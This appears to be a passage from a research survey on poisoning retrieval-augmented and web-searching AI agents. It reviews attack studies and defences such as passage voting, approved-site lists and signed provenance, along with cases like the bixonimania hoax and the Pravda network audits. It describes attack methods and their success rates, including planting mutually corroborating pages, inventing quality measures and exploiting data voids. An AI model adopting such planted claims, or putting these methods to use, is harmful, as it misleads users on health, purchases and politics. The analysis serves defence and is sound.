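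Besides reading more passages, Zou and colleagues tried three other defences. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate only to between 79% and 93%. Deleting exact duplicates changed nothing, because the planted texts all differed. Filtering out texts that a language model scores as improbable would also have removed many legitimate texts. The planted texts did not change the answers to any of 1,000 other questions, so a developer who tested only general accuracy would not have noticed them.

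A simple agent that searched in several steps gave the planted answer 52% to 72% of the time. All these figures come from tests of models released by 2023, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 100 questions with short factual answers per database.

### Attacks that need only one text

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that planting enough texts to outnumber the genuine ones takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question. They report that it succeeded more often than earlier attacks and got past four defences. It assumes that the attacker also knows the correct answer, but an attacker with access to the system could probably learn it by asking the question beforehand. The attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025) also needs only one text.

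A single planted text can determine a model's answer because a model that reads all its passages together doesn't count them, and one passage can change how it treats the rest. A defence that gives each passage one vote can stop one planted text more easily than five. Two genuine passages can outvote one planted passage, but if all five passages are planted, there are no genuine ones to outvote them.

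However, there may not be two honest passages that answer the question. Zhang and colleagues looked at the top five passages for each of 50 ordinary questions and found that most questions had fewer than three relevant passages. If only one honest passage answers the question, a single planted text ties the vote.

### Current agents and planted web pages

Researchers can't plant false pages on the live web without misleading real people. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 34 studies and found none that followed planted pages through a commercial deep research product to its final report. Experiments on current models instead use a private copy of part of the web or add planted results to real ones.

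*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 120 shopping questions, using a collection of 72,039 real pages and 770 planted ones that promoted invented brands. The table shows how often four of the agents spoke favourably of an invented brand after seeing a planted page about it.

| Model | Bare claim | Claim with apparent corroboration | Same, with a prompt urging caution |
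|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 69.4% | 60.3% |

The cautious prompt made agents look for independent evidence more often, but they found and read some in only about 17% of runs, up from 2%. It also made them process about a quarter more text. Letting models reason before answering also helped, lowering the rate by 9 to 20 percentage points in the two models tested with and without reasoning.

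Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, found lower rates when they put planted results at or near the top of saved Google results. They asked 13 models for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models recommended the attacker's choice in 13.4% of tests on average, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Hidden commands to the model worked only 0.3% of the time on average. Attacks that used several planted sources which seemed to agree independently succeeded 24.8% of the time, and attacks in which the planted sources cited one another succeeded 37.2% of the time. Current models seem much better at refusing instructions from a web page than at doubting its evidence.

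When Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one planted source to 55% with two different sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made little difference, though repetition had mattered far more in the older open models that Schuster and colleagues tested. This test used only one model, but newer models may have learned to ignore copies. That would not protect them against someone who writes three different pages.

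Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect score, but it also wrongly rejected real software. In a separate test with no planted results, Chen and colleagues asked it to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent, and it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases. GPT-5.4-mini handled all ten correctly. But when the researchers planted an invented add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time, despite having failed only 0.8% of the main tests. A model's resistance on one kind of question therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance on another.

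Luo and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which agents built on three current models compared five invented products in each of 20 categories. Three planted pages praising the attacker's product made it the agent's first choice in 0% of runs when there were 18 honest pages on the category and 6% when there were six. The agents nearly always cited the planted pages, but they sided with the honest majority.

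Two differences between the tests may explain why Bi and colleagues found higher rates. They counted even a weak recommendation, such as "worth considering", while Luo and colleagues counted only first place. More importantly, the real pages didn't mention the brands Bi and colleagues invented, whereas in Luo and colleagues' test, honest reviews covered the attacker's product and rated others higher. Planted claims probably work best on subjects that honest pages don't cover.

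A less direct approach worked better. When the planted pages introduced an invented quality measure on which the attacker's product did well, the product became the first choice in 16% of runs with more honest pages and 28% with fewer. No honest page contradicted the measure, because the attacker had made it up. For two of the models, a prompt to cross-check sources cut the attack's success rate from 20% to 8.8%. When nothing was planted, the same prompt cut correct recommendations from 100% to 86.2%, mostly because the agents sometimes recommended nothing. The models ran with reasoning turned off, so these rates may be higher than in normal use.

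### Answering from each document separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG, which keeps one document from affecting how the model reads another. For a multiple-choice question, it works as follows:

1. The system retrieves a fixed number of passages, for example ten.
2. The model answers the question ten times, each time seeing only one passage, and may reply "I don't know".
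3. Software discards the "I don't know" replies and counts the others.
4. The answer with the most votes wins.

If an attacker plants *m* texts, they push the *m* lowest-ranked honest passages out of the ten. Among the honest passages that remain, let *w* be the votes for the leading answer and *r* the votes for the runner-up. The planted texts can add at most *m* votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

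*w* − *r* > *m*

Suppose the question is whether a museum opened in 1986 or 1987, and 1986 is right. In this invented example, ten honest passages give, in order of rank, 1986, 1986, 1987, 1986, 1987, 1986, no answer, 1986, 1986 and no answer. The attacker's texts all give 1987.

| Planted texts | Honest votes for 1986 | Honest votes for 1987 | Total for 1987 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1986 |
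| 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1986 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1986 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1987 |

The vote tolerates two planted texts. If the attacker had chosen a year that no honest passage gave, such as 1990, three planted texts would still have lost by four votes to three. An attacker therefore does better by promoting a mistake that honest pages already make. At best, if all ten honest passages agreed, the vote would tolerate four planted texts, and five would produce a tie.

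Free-text answers are harder to count because replies such as "1986" and "it opened in May 1986" give the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each reply, keeps those that appear in enough replies, and has the model write an answer from them without seeing the passages again. Another version combines the model's next-word predictions from the separate passages as it writes each word.

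When one of ten passages was planted, Xiang and colleagues' defence guaranteed a correct answer to 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news, whatever the planted text contained. For short written answers, the best guaranteed figure was 38%. The defence did better than its guarantee against actual attacks. The small model Mistral-7B gave the planted answer to 80% of the short-answer questions without the defence and to 15% with its keyword version. In practice, though, the number of planted passages is unknown, so it is also unclear whether the guarantee covers a given answer.

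The defence lowers accuracy when no documents have been planted and an answer depends on several passages, as the calculation of London's share of UK output did. Suppose an agent normally answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and ten of those answers combine information from different pages. If the agent gets all ten wrong because it answers from each page separately, its accuracy falls to 60%.

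The defence's effect on answer quality varied with the task and the method. On short answers about recent news, Mistral-7B was right 69% of the time without the defence, 71% with the keyword version and 62% with the next-word version. On short biographies, the defence lowered the model's quality score from 78 out of 100 to between 63 and 71. Responses also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence.

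Whether a loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Under attack, Mistral-7B was right 16% of the time without the defence and 56% with the next-word version. Let *x* be the share of questions that attackers target. The two methods break even when

69(1 − *x*) + 16*x* = 62(1 − *x*) + 56*x*

This gives *x* = 7/47, or about 15%. Few systems face attacks that often, so the next-word version would usually do more harm than good on these questions. The keyword version did no harm here, so it would be worth using even if attacks were rare.

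These figures come only from older models, Mistral-7B and Llama 2, and a stronger model may lose less accuracy. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which develops a related method of combining answers, includes the newer GPT-5-mini. Its standard test uses a light attack, in which one of eight passages is planted (a fifth, rounded down).

Agents that search repeatedly are harder to protect. Luo and colleagues point out that guarantees of this kind cover a single round of retrieval, while an agent's next search depends on what it has just read. A planted page can steer that search without stating the final answer. Voting also fails when an attacker controls enough websites or when most genuine pages share the same error.

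### Approved sites and signed records

A developer can instead limit an agent to a list of approved sites. This excludes any website an attacker sets up, so the attacker must place the false claim on a site the developer already trusts. This is often possible because many useful sites let the public post. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Luo et al., 2026) found that 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved by three open research agents came from such sites, as did 12.1% of citations in commercial systems such as Gemini Deep Research. In the study's simulated attacks, changing about 13 words on one frequently retrieved page was enough for agents to cite it in 38% to 51% of their reports.

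Removing every site with public contributions would close this route, but the agent would lose forum posts about rare product faults, patients' accounts of side effects, and Wikipedia. A short list of allowed sites can also weaken a majority vote by leaving fewer passages to count. If all the genuine passages agree, their answer still wins when four of ten passages are planted, but with only four passages it wins only if no more than one is planted. A list is therefore most useful on subjects where a few publishers cover nearly everything that matters, such as legislation or drug labels.

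Signed provenance records instead help detect forged or altered documents. A publisher digitally signs a document with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The C2PA standard attaches such records to images, video and other files. An agent could use them to detect a fake copy of a newspaper article, or a page that someone altered between the publisher and the agent.

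A valid signature shows who published a text, but not whether the text is true. Thomas Germain could have put a valid signature on his false blog post about the hot-dog championship. A forum that signs its pages also signs any false comments on them. Signatures do make it easier to hold a publisher responsible and to notice when several pages come from the same publisher, unless that publisher signs them with different keys.

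| Problem | Separate answering | Approved sites | Signed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| False page on the attacker's own site | Stops it if honest answers lead by enough | Stop it | Don't stop it |
| False comment or edit on a trusted site | Stops it if honest answers lead by enough | Don't stop it | Don't stop it |
| Page altered after publication | Stops it if honest answers lead by enough | Don't stop it | Reveal it |
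| Error that most honest pages repeat | Doesn't stop it | Don't stop it | Don't stop it |
| What honest users lose | Answers that combine several pages | Everything off the list | Unsigned pages, if the agent requires signatures |

The three methods can work together, with a list or signatures reducing the number of planted texts before the vote. Luo and colleagues tested another way to record provenance, in which the agent marks any idea it has found on only one site and gives it less weight. This lowered the success rate of the attack that used the invented quality measure from 20% to 15% and did not reduce accuracy on clean data. When the attacker mentioned the measure on a second site, nearly all the benefit disappeared.

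### From chosen questions to ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the questions and then planted texts to match. Someone asking an ordinary question faces a risk that also depends on whether anyone has targeted it:

*risk = P(someone targeted the question) × P(search returns the text) × P(model adopts its answer)*

None of the experiments measures the first factor. Zou and colleagues measured the second in fixed databases with known retrievers, but a commercial search engine ranks far more pages and tries to filter out spam. Chen and colleagues set the second factor to 1 by putting the planted results near the top, and Bi and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent saw a planted page. The percentages from these last two studies therefore estimate only the third factor.

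Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers have targeted one question in 1,000 and their pages appear in half of the searches for those questions. With Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 31.4%, the overall risk is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.314, or about one answer in 6,400, but it is about one in six for a person who asks a targeted question. Attackers are likely to target questions where a wrong answer earns them money or influence.

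The experiments could also underestimate the danger. Their attackers mostly planted a fixed set of texts and never revised them. A real attacker can publish more pages, ask a public chatbot the target question every day, and keep the pages that change its answers. Companies and political groups that already plant claims on the open web can do this.

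## Planted claims on the open web

Some of the evidence on planted claims comes from people who published a false claim on the open web and then asked commercial chatbots about it. The rest comes from audits of claims that companies or political groups had planted.

### An invented eye disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly turned people's eyelids pink and made them itch. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how a word gets from the web into a chatbot's answers. She expected a university and a named researcher to add credibility, so she invented both. She also put the word in blog posts so it would appear in several places.

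The first post appeared on the blogging site Medium in mid-March. Two papers followed on a preprint server, which hosts studies that haven't been through peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), posted on 26 April, described software that detected the disease with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Skanesson and colleagues, 2024), posted on 6 May, reported a trial of blue light.

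Anyone who read either paper through would have recognised a hoax. The first includes the words "this entire paper is made up" and labels one of its own references fictional. The participants in the second are "fifty made-up individuals". Both name the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser". A model with medical knowledge could also have caught factual errors without recognising the jokes. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that is mostly green, yellow and red. The second lists patients with skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

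Most of these signs are in the body of the papers. Apart from the wavelengths, the first paper's abstract looks ordinary, and it states that the disease affects about 1 in 90,000 people. A search tool that passed only the abstract to a model would have left out the admission that the paper was fake. So whether the paper supports the figure depends on how much of it the reader considers, as with the Wikipedia page that gave two dates for Bob Marley's museum.

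Chatbots soon described bixonimania as a real disease. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said it was caused by excessive exposure to blue light. Some questions named the disease, while others asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström gave only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

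The disease then appeared in a medical journal, *Cureus*, in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and says research on the mechanism is under way. The claim now had a peer-reviewed source, much as the "Brazilian aardvark" had acquired a newspaper article. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the claim more credible to chatbots, but her account includes no before-and-after measurements.

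The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after it was published. The *Retraction* notice for Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026) identifies three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and states that the editorial staff had lost confidence in the work's "accuracy or provenance". The authors disagreed with the decision. None of their measurements depended on the sentence about bixonimania, but the editors had reason to doubt the rest of the article because the authors had apparently not read a reference they cited.

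*Nature* reported the hoax on 7 April. Three days later the preprint server replaced the second paper, which had been online for almost two years, with a notice titled *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024). The notice gives fabricated content as the reason and still lists the invented authors.

### Live search or training

Osmanovic Thunström presents the hoax mainly as a demonstration of how training works. Developers train models on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so a word on the web can end up in a model. The dates suggest that the chatbots' earliest answers about the disease came from web search instead. ThePrint's *Researchers published fake studies on a made-up disease. AI fell for it* (2026) reports that chatbots were treating the disease as real by mid-April 2024, about a month after the first blog post and before either preprint was public. Developers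 usually need months to get from collecting text to releasing a model, so the models in use that April had almost certainly finished their main training before the disease's name existed. Copilot, Gemini and the search engine Perplexity could all search the web, where the blog posts were already available.

ThePrint nevertheless attributes the answers to the preprints and to training. Perplexity did give the same prevalence as the first preprint, 1 in 90,000, which points to that preprint. Either Perplexity gave that answer after 26 April, or it found the number in a blog post.

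A chatbot can also describe an invented disease without any source. If a user asks whether pink eyelids might be bixonimania, a model can write a plausible reply using only the name and symptom in the question. This could explain some of ChatGPT's answers.

Later models could realistically have learned about the disease in training, from the blog posts, the preprints and the *Cureus* article. ThePrint reported that in March 2026 some models said the disease was "not widely recognized", while others called it a "proposed subtype of periorbital melanosis". The second phrase resembles the *Cureus* article, whereas the preprints use "periorbital hyperpigmentation". That answer probably comes from the article, but the models could have read it during training or found it in a search.

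Two tests would help show whether a model learned about the invented disease in training or found it through search. A researcher could ask the model about the disease with its search tool turned off, and could also ask about a second invented disease that nobody had mentioned online. If the model described the first disease without searching but didn't recognise the second, it probably learned the first in training. The distinction affects how to fix the problem, because removing a page from a search index stops new searches from finding it, but a model that has learned the claim may keep repeating it and may search for another page to cite.

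### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog championship is a much clearer case of live search, because chatbots' answers changed within 24 hours, too soon for training to be the cause. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that Lily Ray, a search engine optimisation specialist, told him companies were influencing chatbots with ordinary posts on their own websites. He wrote a post called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his little-visited personal site. He ranked himself first and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part.

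Both Google and ChatGPT repeated the ranking. A second post, about traffic police who are good with hula hoops, also worked. When the interviewer searched for the subject during the recording, Google's AI Overview described the invented Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland as directing traffic with hoops.

According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the hot-dog topic, which made the subject easy to dominate. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published an article that named her the champion, but the chatbot still named Germain. By then the claim about him had appeared on his website, in his BBC article and in several blog posts. Germain suspects the BBC article helped him keep the title, even though it explained that the championship was invented. If he is right, the system treated a correction as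 confirmation. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one failed attempt and Germain couldn't remember whether it involved Google or ChatGPT.

Google replied that the searches in the hot-dog test were unrealistic, which is fair, but Germain also found poor sourcing on topics people do search for. Answers about a medical product relied on a fake study from the company selling it, and financial advice drew on sponsored content. He also cites a study of requests for the best product of some kind, in which ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post ranking itself first in about 44% of cases.

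Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, reports that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. He also describes a Cornell Tech paper that shows why Google will struggle to enforce this rule at the source.

Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that AI Overviews now cite these self-ranking lists 38% less. When AI answers did cite such a list, 83% of them left out the company that wrote it. A count of citations, like the 44% for ChatGPT, can therefore greatly overstate how often AI answers repeat a company's recommendation of itself. Citing the list is still odd, because the reader gets a link to one company's advertising as evidence for an answer about its competitors.

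### Two audits of the Pravda network

Political groups plant claims on a larger scale. The Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, publishes pro-Russian stories in bulk. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. It worded each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers. McKenzie Sadeghi and Isis Blachez, who wrote the report, argued that this reflected LLM grooming, the tactic of flooding the web with false claims so that they enter chatbots' training data or search results.

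A second audit, published that October, was much more reassuring. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Links to the Pravda network appeared in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the link to support the claim.

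The 34 links depended heavily on the type of question:

| Questions | Answers | Answers with a link to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Five adapted from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five matching details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Three about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

The choice of questions explains only part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 false answers were to NewsGuard's questions, the rate on those questions would be 21/160, or 13%. Alyukov and colleagues adapted the questions but did not repeat NewsGuard's whole test, so requests to write propaganda may account for some of the remaining difference.

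The two groups also disagree about what counts as repeating a claim. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing answers that repeat a false claim with answers that flag it as disinformation. But NewsGuard reported debunks separately, at about 48% of answers, so the disagreement is probably about answers that fall in between. The second audit found many of these. Of the 30 answers that linked to the network without using it to support a claim, about a third presented its stories as part of a set of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly called the linked website a source of disinformation. If every answer with either a supported claim or a Pravda link counted as a failure, the failure rate would rise from 5% to about 12%. Nobody can adjust NewsGuard's figure in the same way, because it didn't publish all its prompts or its coding rules.

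The results also depend on which chatbots are tested. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers in both cities, accounting for 14 of the 21 false answers. Nearly all the links came from Copilot. It answered the ten narrow questions 80 times, so it must have linked to the network in roughly 40% of those answers, although the overall figure was only 8%. NewsGuard's average over ten chatbots could also hide large differences. The companies may also have changed their systems in the weeks between NewsGuard's report and the second audit on 22 April.

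Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often chatbots spread Russian propaganda in general. NewsGuard's figure comes from a set of questions that included hostile ones. The lower figure comes from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times. Except with Gemini, repeated answers to the same question rarely differed, so the repetition added much less information than asking 416 different questions would have.

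### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few or no reliable pages. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed the idea for ordinary search engines. Their *Data Voids* (2019) describes several ways voids arise. Some appear during breaking news, when people search for a place or a name before reporters have published anything. Others appear when a manipulator coins a term, publishes pages that use it, and then promotes it so that people look it up. Bixonimania was a term of this kind, although its inventor did not want to mislead patients.

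Planting a claim takes little effort in a void, meaning a topic that no honest pages cover. Five planted pages among 1,000 honest ones make up about 0.5% of what a search could return, but in a void the same five make up all of it. Better ranking doesn't help there, because the search engine has no honest pages to put first.

A grounding requirement may do the most harm in these cases. A model that has never come across bixonimania might otherwise admit it or make something up. Under the requirement, it finds a page that supports the claim, and the rule favours an answer that cites that page. Neither an audit of the citation nor a vote among pages would catch the error, and a search for corroboration would find more posts by the same person.

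The lack of other sources can itself be evidence, though, if the agent looks for it. A disease that affects 1 in 90,000 people would have about 90,000 sufferers worldwide. Doctors would have written about it before March 2024, so by Goldberg's reasoning about missing news reports, their silence counts against the claim. The technology press would probably also have covered a contest among technology journalists. To reason this way, the agent has to check what the page contains, when the earliest page appeared, and who else has written on the subject. It could then give a true answer that also meets the grounding requirement: "The only sources for bixonimania are blog posts and an unreviewed paper, all from this spring."

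An agent that refused every claim with a single source would reject some true ones, because the first report of a real disease has no earlier literature and many local events have only one reporter. The agent could instead look for things an honest report normally has, such as a university that exists and authors with other publications. The bixonimania papers fail both checks, and the first one spells its university's name two ways. A serious attacker would be more careful, or would use a real university's name.

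Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines show warnings on searches that fall into a data void and pass those warnings on to chatbots. Search engines already show people such warnings, but inconsistently. The researchers also propose that search companies work with news organisations to fill voids in advance. This could help with subjects people are likely to ask about, such as an approaching election, but not with a made-up word like bixonimania, which nobody could have written about before it was invented.

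### Voids and planting together

The title of the study by Alyukov and colleagues presents grooming and data voids as alternatives. They argue that if grooming had worked, links to the Pravda network would have appeared across all types of question. The links appeared only on narrow questions, so they conclude that the cause was missing information rather than manipulation.

This is good evidence that the network hadn't taken over chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects, but it doesn't show that planting had no effect. Someone who can't compete with good journalism has a strong reason to focus on subjects that journalists ignore. The chatbots could also link to Pravda stories only because the network had published them. An answer can therefore result both from a data void, where the web lacks coverage of a subject, and from planting, which puts a page there.

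Data voids and planted claims can each occur without the other. In 2024, Google's AI Overview recommended eating at least one small rock a day, based on a satirical article that was not written to deceive an AI system. Google explained that hardly anyone had written seriously about the question, which left a data void.

| | Few or no reliable pages | Many reliable pages |
|---|---|---|
| Someone planted a false claim | Chatbots repeated bixonimania and the hot-dog championship. | Chatbots didn't link to the Pravda network in 96 answers about widely debunked claims. |
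| Nobody planted one | Google recommended eating rocks. | Germain expects good answers on Plato's main ideas, which many sources describe in the same way. |

Inventing a detail also creates a data void, because reliable sources don't refute an accusation about a particular laboratory until someone hears it and checks it. Five questions in the second audit concerned such details, which appeared only in Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. For those questions, the network created both the claim and the void around it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially, which is hard to reconcile with treating voids and manipulation as rival explanations.

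Counting links is also a poor test of grooming through training. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 did so without a Pravda link. Gemini gave most of the false answers but rarely, if ever, linked to the network. Either a model that had learned the claims in training or one that just agreed with the question's wording would behave this way, so these answers don't establish that grooming worked. But data voids explain the links much better than they explain the false answers.

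A search company could test the effect of planting directly by removing the network's pages from a copy of its index, asking the same questions again, and comparing the answers. If the chatbot found another unreliable page with the same claim, the void would matter more than this network. If the false claim disappeared, it had depended on the planted pages, even though the void had made them easy to find.

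### How many people see these answers

Published cases are a poor guide to how often planted claims succeed. A reporter whose false page goes unnoticed usually has no story, so failures like Notopoulos's rarely become public. Companies that succeed have little reason to admit it. Publicity also changes what chatbots and search engines return. After *Nature* reported the bixonimania hoax, several chatbots corrected their answers, and searches for the disease now return articles about the hoax.

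A larger study could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could invent a hundred harmless terms, choose at random which ones appear only in a blog post and which also get a preprint, and ask chatbots about all of them every day. They could then count the terms that chatbots never treat as real, and measure how much a preprint adds to the chance that they do. But the study would also put a hundred false claims on the web. Osmanovic Thunström consulted an ethics adviser and chose a condition that wasn't dangerous, and the invented condition still ended up in a medical journal.

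Even that study wouldn't show how often ordinary users meet planted claims, because researchers would still be asking the questions. Alyukov and colleagues think such encounters are rare, since they happen only when a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. This is plausible, but they had no data on real use, and they call on AI companies to publish some.

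A rare event can still affect many people. Gizmodo puts ChatGPT's audience at 800 million. If one user in 10,000 asked one question about a planted claim each week, and 5% of the answers supported the claim, as in the second audit, ChatGPT would give 4,000 false answers a week. The rate of one in 10,000 is a guess, and the true rate could easily be a hundred times higher or lower.

The rate also depends on what the planters do. Hardly anyone searches for bixonimania by chance, but a person who sees the word in a social media post may well ask a chatbot what it means. Planters who promote an invented term increase the number of people asking about it and also supply the page that answers them. Google and OpenAI could look for this in their records by counting questions about terms that first appeared on the web only weeks earlier and checking which pages their systems cited.

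## Whether readers check citations

The bixonimania hoax was obvious only to people who read the papers. The case for citations as a safeguard assumes that readers do open the cited pages, or that other people or software do it for them. For one reader and one error,

*P(caught) = P(reader opens the page) × P(reader notices the problem, having opened it)*

A reader who opens a cited page may find that it doesn't contain the claim, a problem that audits show is common. If the page does contain the claim and is wrong, the reader will notice only if something on the page reveals the error.

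### How citations affect trust

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people online and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers' software cut them to three sentences. For some participants, the software then searched Google for the text of the answer and attached the first result or the first five as numbered citations. Other participants got citations to unrelated pages, which had been found for earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

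| Citations shown | Ratings | Average trust | Participants who checked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 | Nothing to check |
| One | 959 | 8.10 | 24 of 96 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 | 59 of 101 |

One citation raised trust by 0.37 points and five raised it by 0.44, which isn't a significant difference. Both effects are small, less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the ratings. The cited answers didn't deserve any extra trust on average, because the software added the citations after the chatbot had finished writing.

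Ding and colleagues' evidence that trust rose even with random citations is weaker than their abstract suggests. In a regression, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, which leaves a gain of 0.13 over no citations. They didn't test that gain directly. Its standard error, estimated from the number of ratings, is about 0.11, so the gain could easily be chance. Their analysis also treats a person's ten ratings as independent, which makes every estimate look more precise than it is.

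Participants seldom checked the citations, which is better evidence that the mere presence of a citation matters. Each citation was a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over it. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. For the other 90%, they had no way to tell a relevant citation from a random one, so most of the rise in trust was a response to a number in brackets.

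This also makes the 0.27-point penalty for random citations hard to explain. If only the checked answers caused it, participants would have had to mark those down by about 2.7 points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, less than one point below the average for all answers with citations. Part of the penalty probably reflects chance differences between the people in the two groups.

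### Doubt can come before the check

Ding and colleagues also report "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations". The experiment can't show that checking lowered trust. The researchers assigned the citations at random, but participants chose whether to check them, and people who already doubted an answer had more reason to do so. The researchers' own theory predicts this, since it adopts the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that people who trust someone monitor them less. Their regression likewise uses trust to predict checking.

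Participants who checked a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's next few answers any less, which also counts against the idea that checking lowered trust. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to choose at random which participants must open the link.

Doubt can also come from the answer itself. In Sohn, Hong and Park's 2025 pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, people answered quiz questions with a chatbot's help. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and some included a working link to an unrelated page. Participants clicked a "View Source" button for 70% of the answers that expressed uncertainty and 30% of the others.

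| Share of answers accepted | Without "I'm not sure" | With "I'm not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Citation matches the answer | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Citation doesn't match | 60.0% | 50.0% |

The researchers conclude that stated uncertainty mainly reduces acceptance when the citation doesn't match. But the study had only six participants, and each cell covers 60 answers. Stating uncertainty reduced acceptance by six answers when the citations didn't match and by four when they did, so the conclusion depends on a difference of two answers. The figures also imply that participants accepted nearly all the unchecked answers with unrelated links but only about 62% of those with matching links, even though the links looked the same until someone clicked them.

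The increase in checking is large enough to justify a proper test, using a chatbot that says "I'm not sure" only when it is more likely to be wrong. Here the phrase was unrelated to accuracy, and people who see such a warning on every answer may learn to ignore it.

### How often people open the links

The best field data come from the Pew Research Center, which recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. These differences remained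 after the researchers adjusted for query type and each person's habits, but the study is observational, so AI Overviews may not have caused the differences.

The 1% figure probably misses some clicks. The researchers counted only the first three links in each AI Overview, and according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources. They also reran the searches in April to see what the summaries contained, so some people had seen a different version from the one analyzed. Clicking an ordinary result can also be a way to check. But even if every click of either kind was a check, fewer than one visit in ten included one.

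A low rate of checking isn't always careless, because many searches, such as one for a film's running time, don't need it. But people also check little when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%. Their satisfaction averaged above 4 out of 5 for most systems, including some with poor references.

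### Votes for answers with more citations

Readers who don't open citations can still count them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search. They fitted a standard model of such contests, in which each answer has a score *r* and

*P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))*

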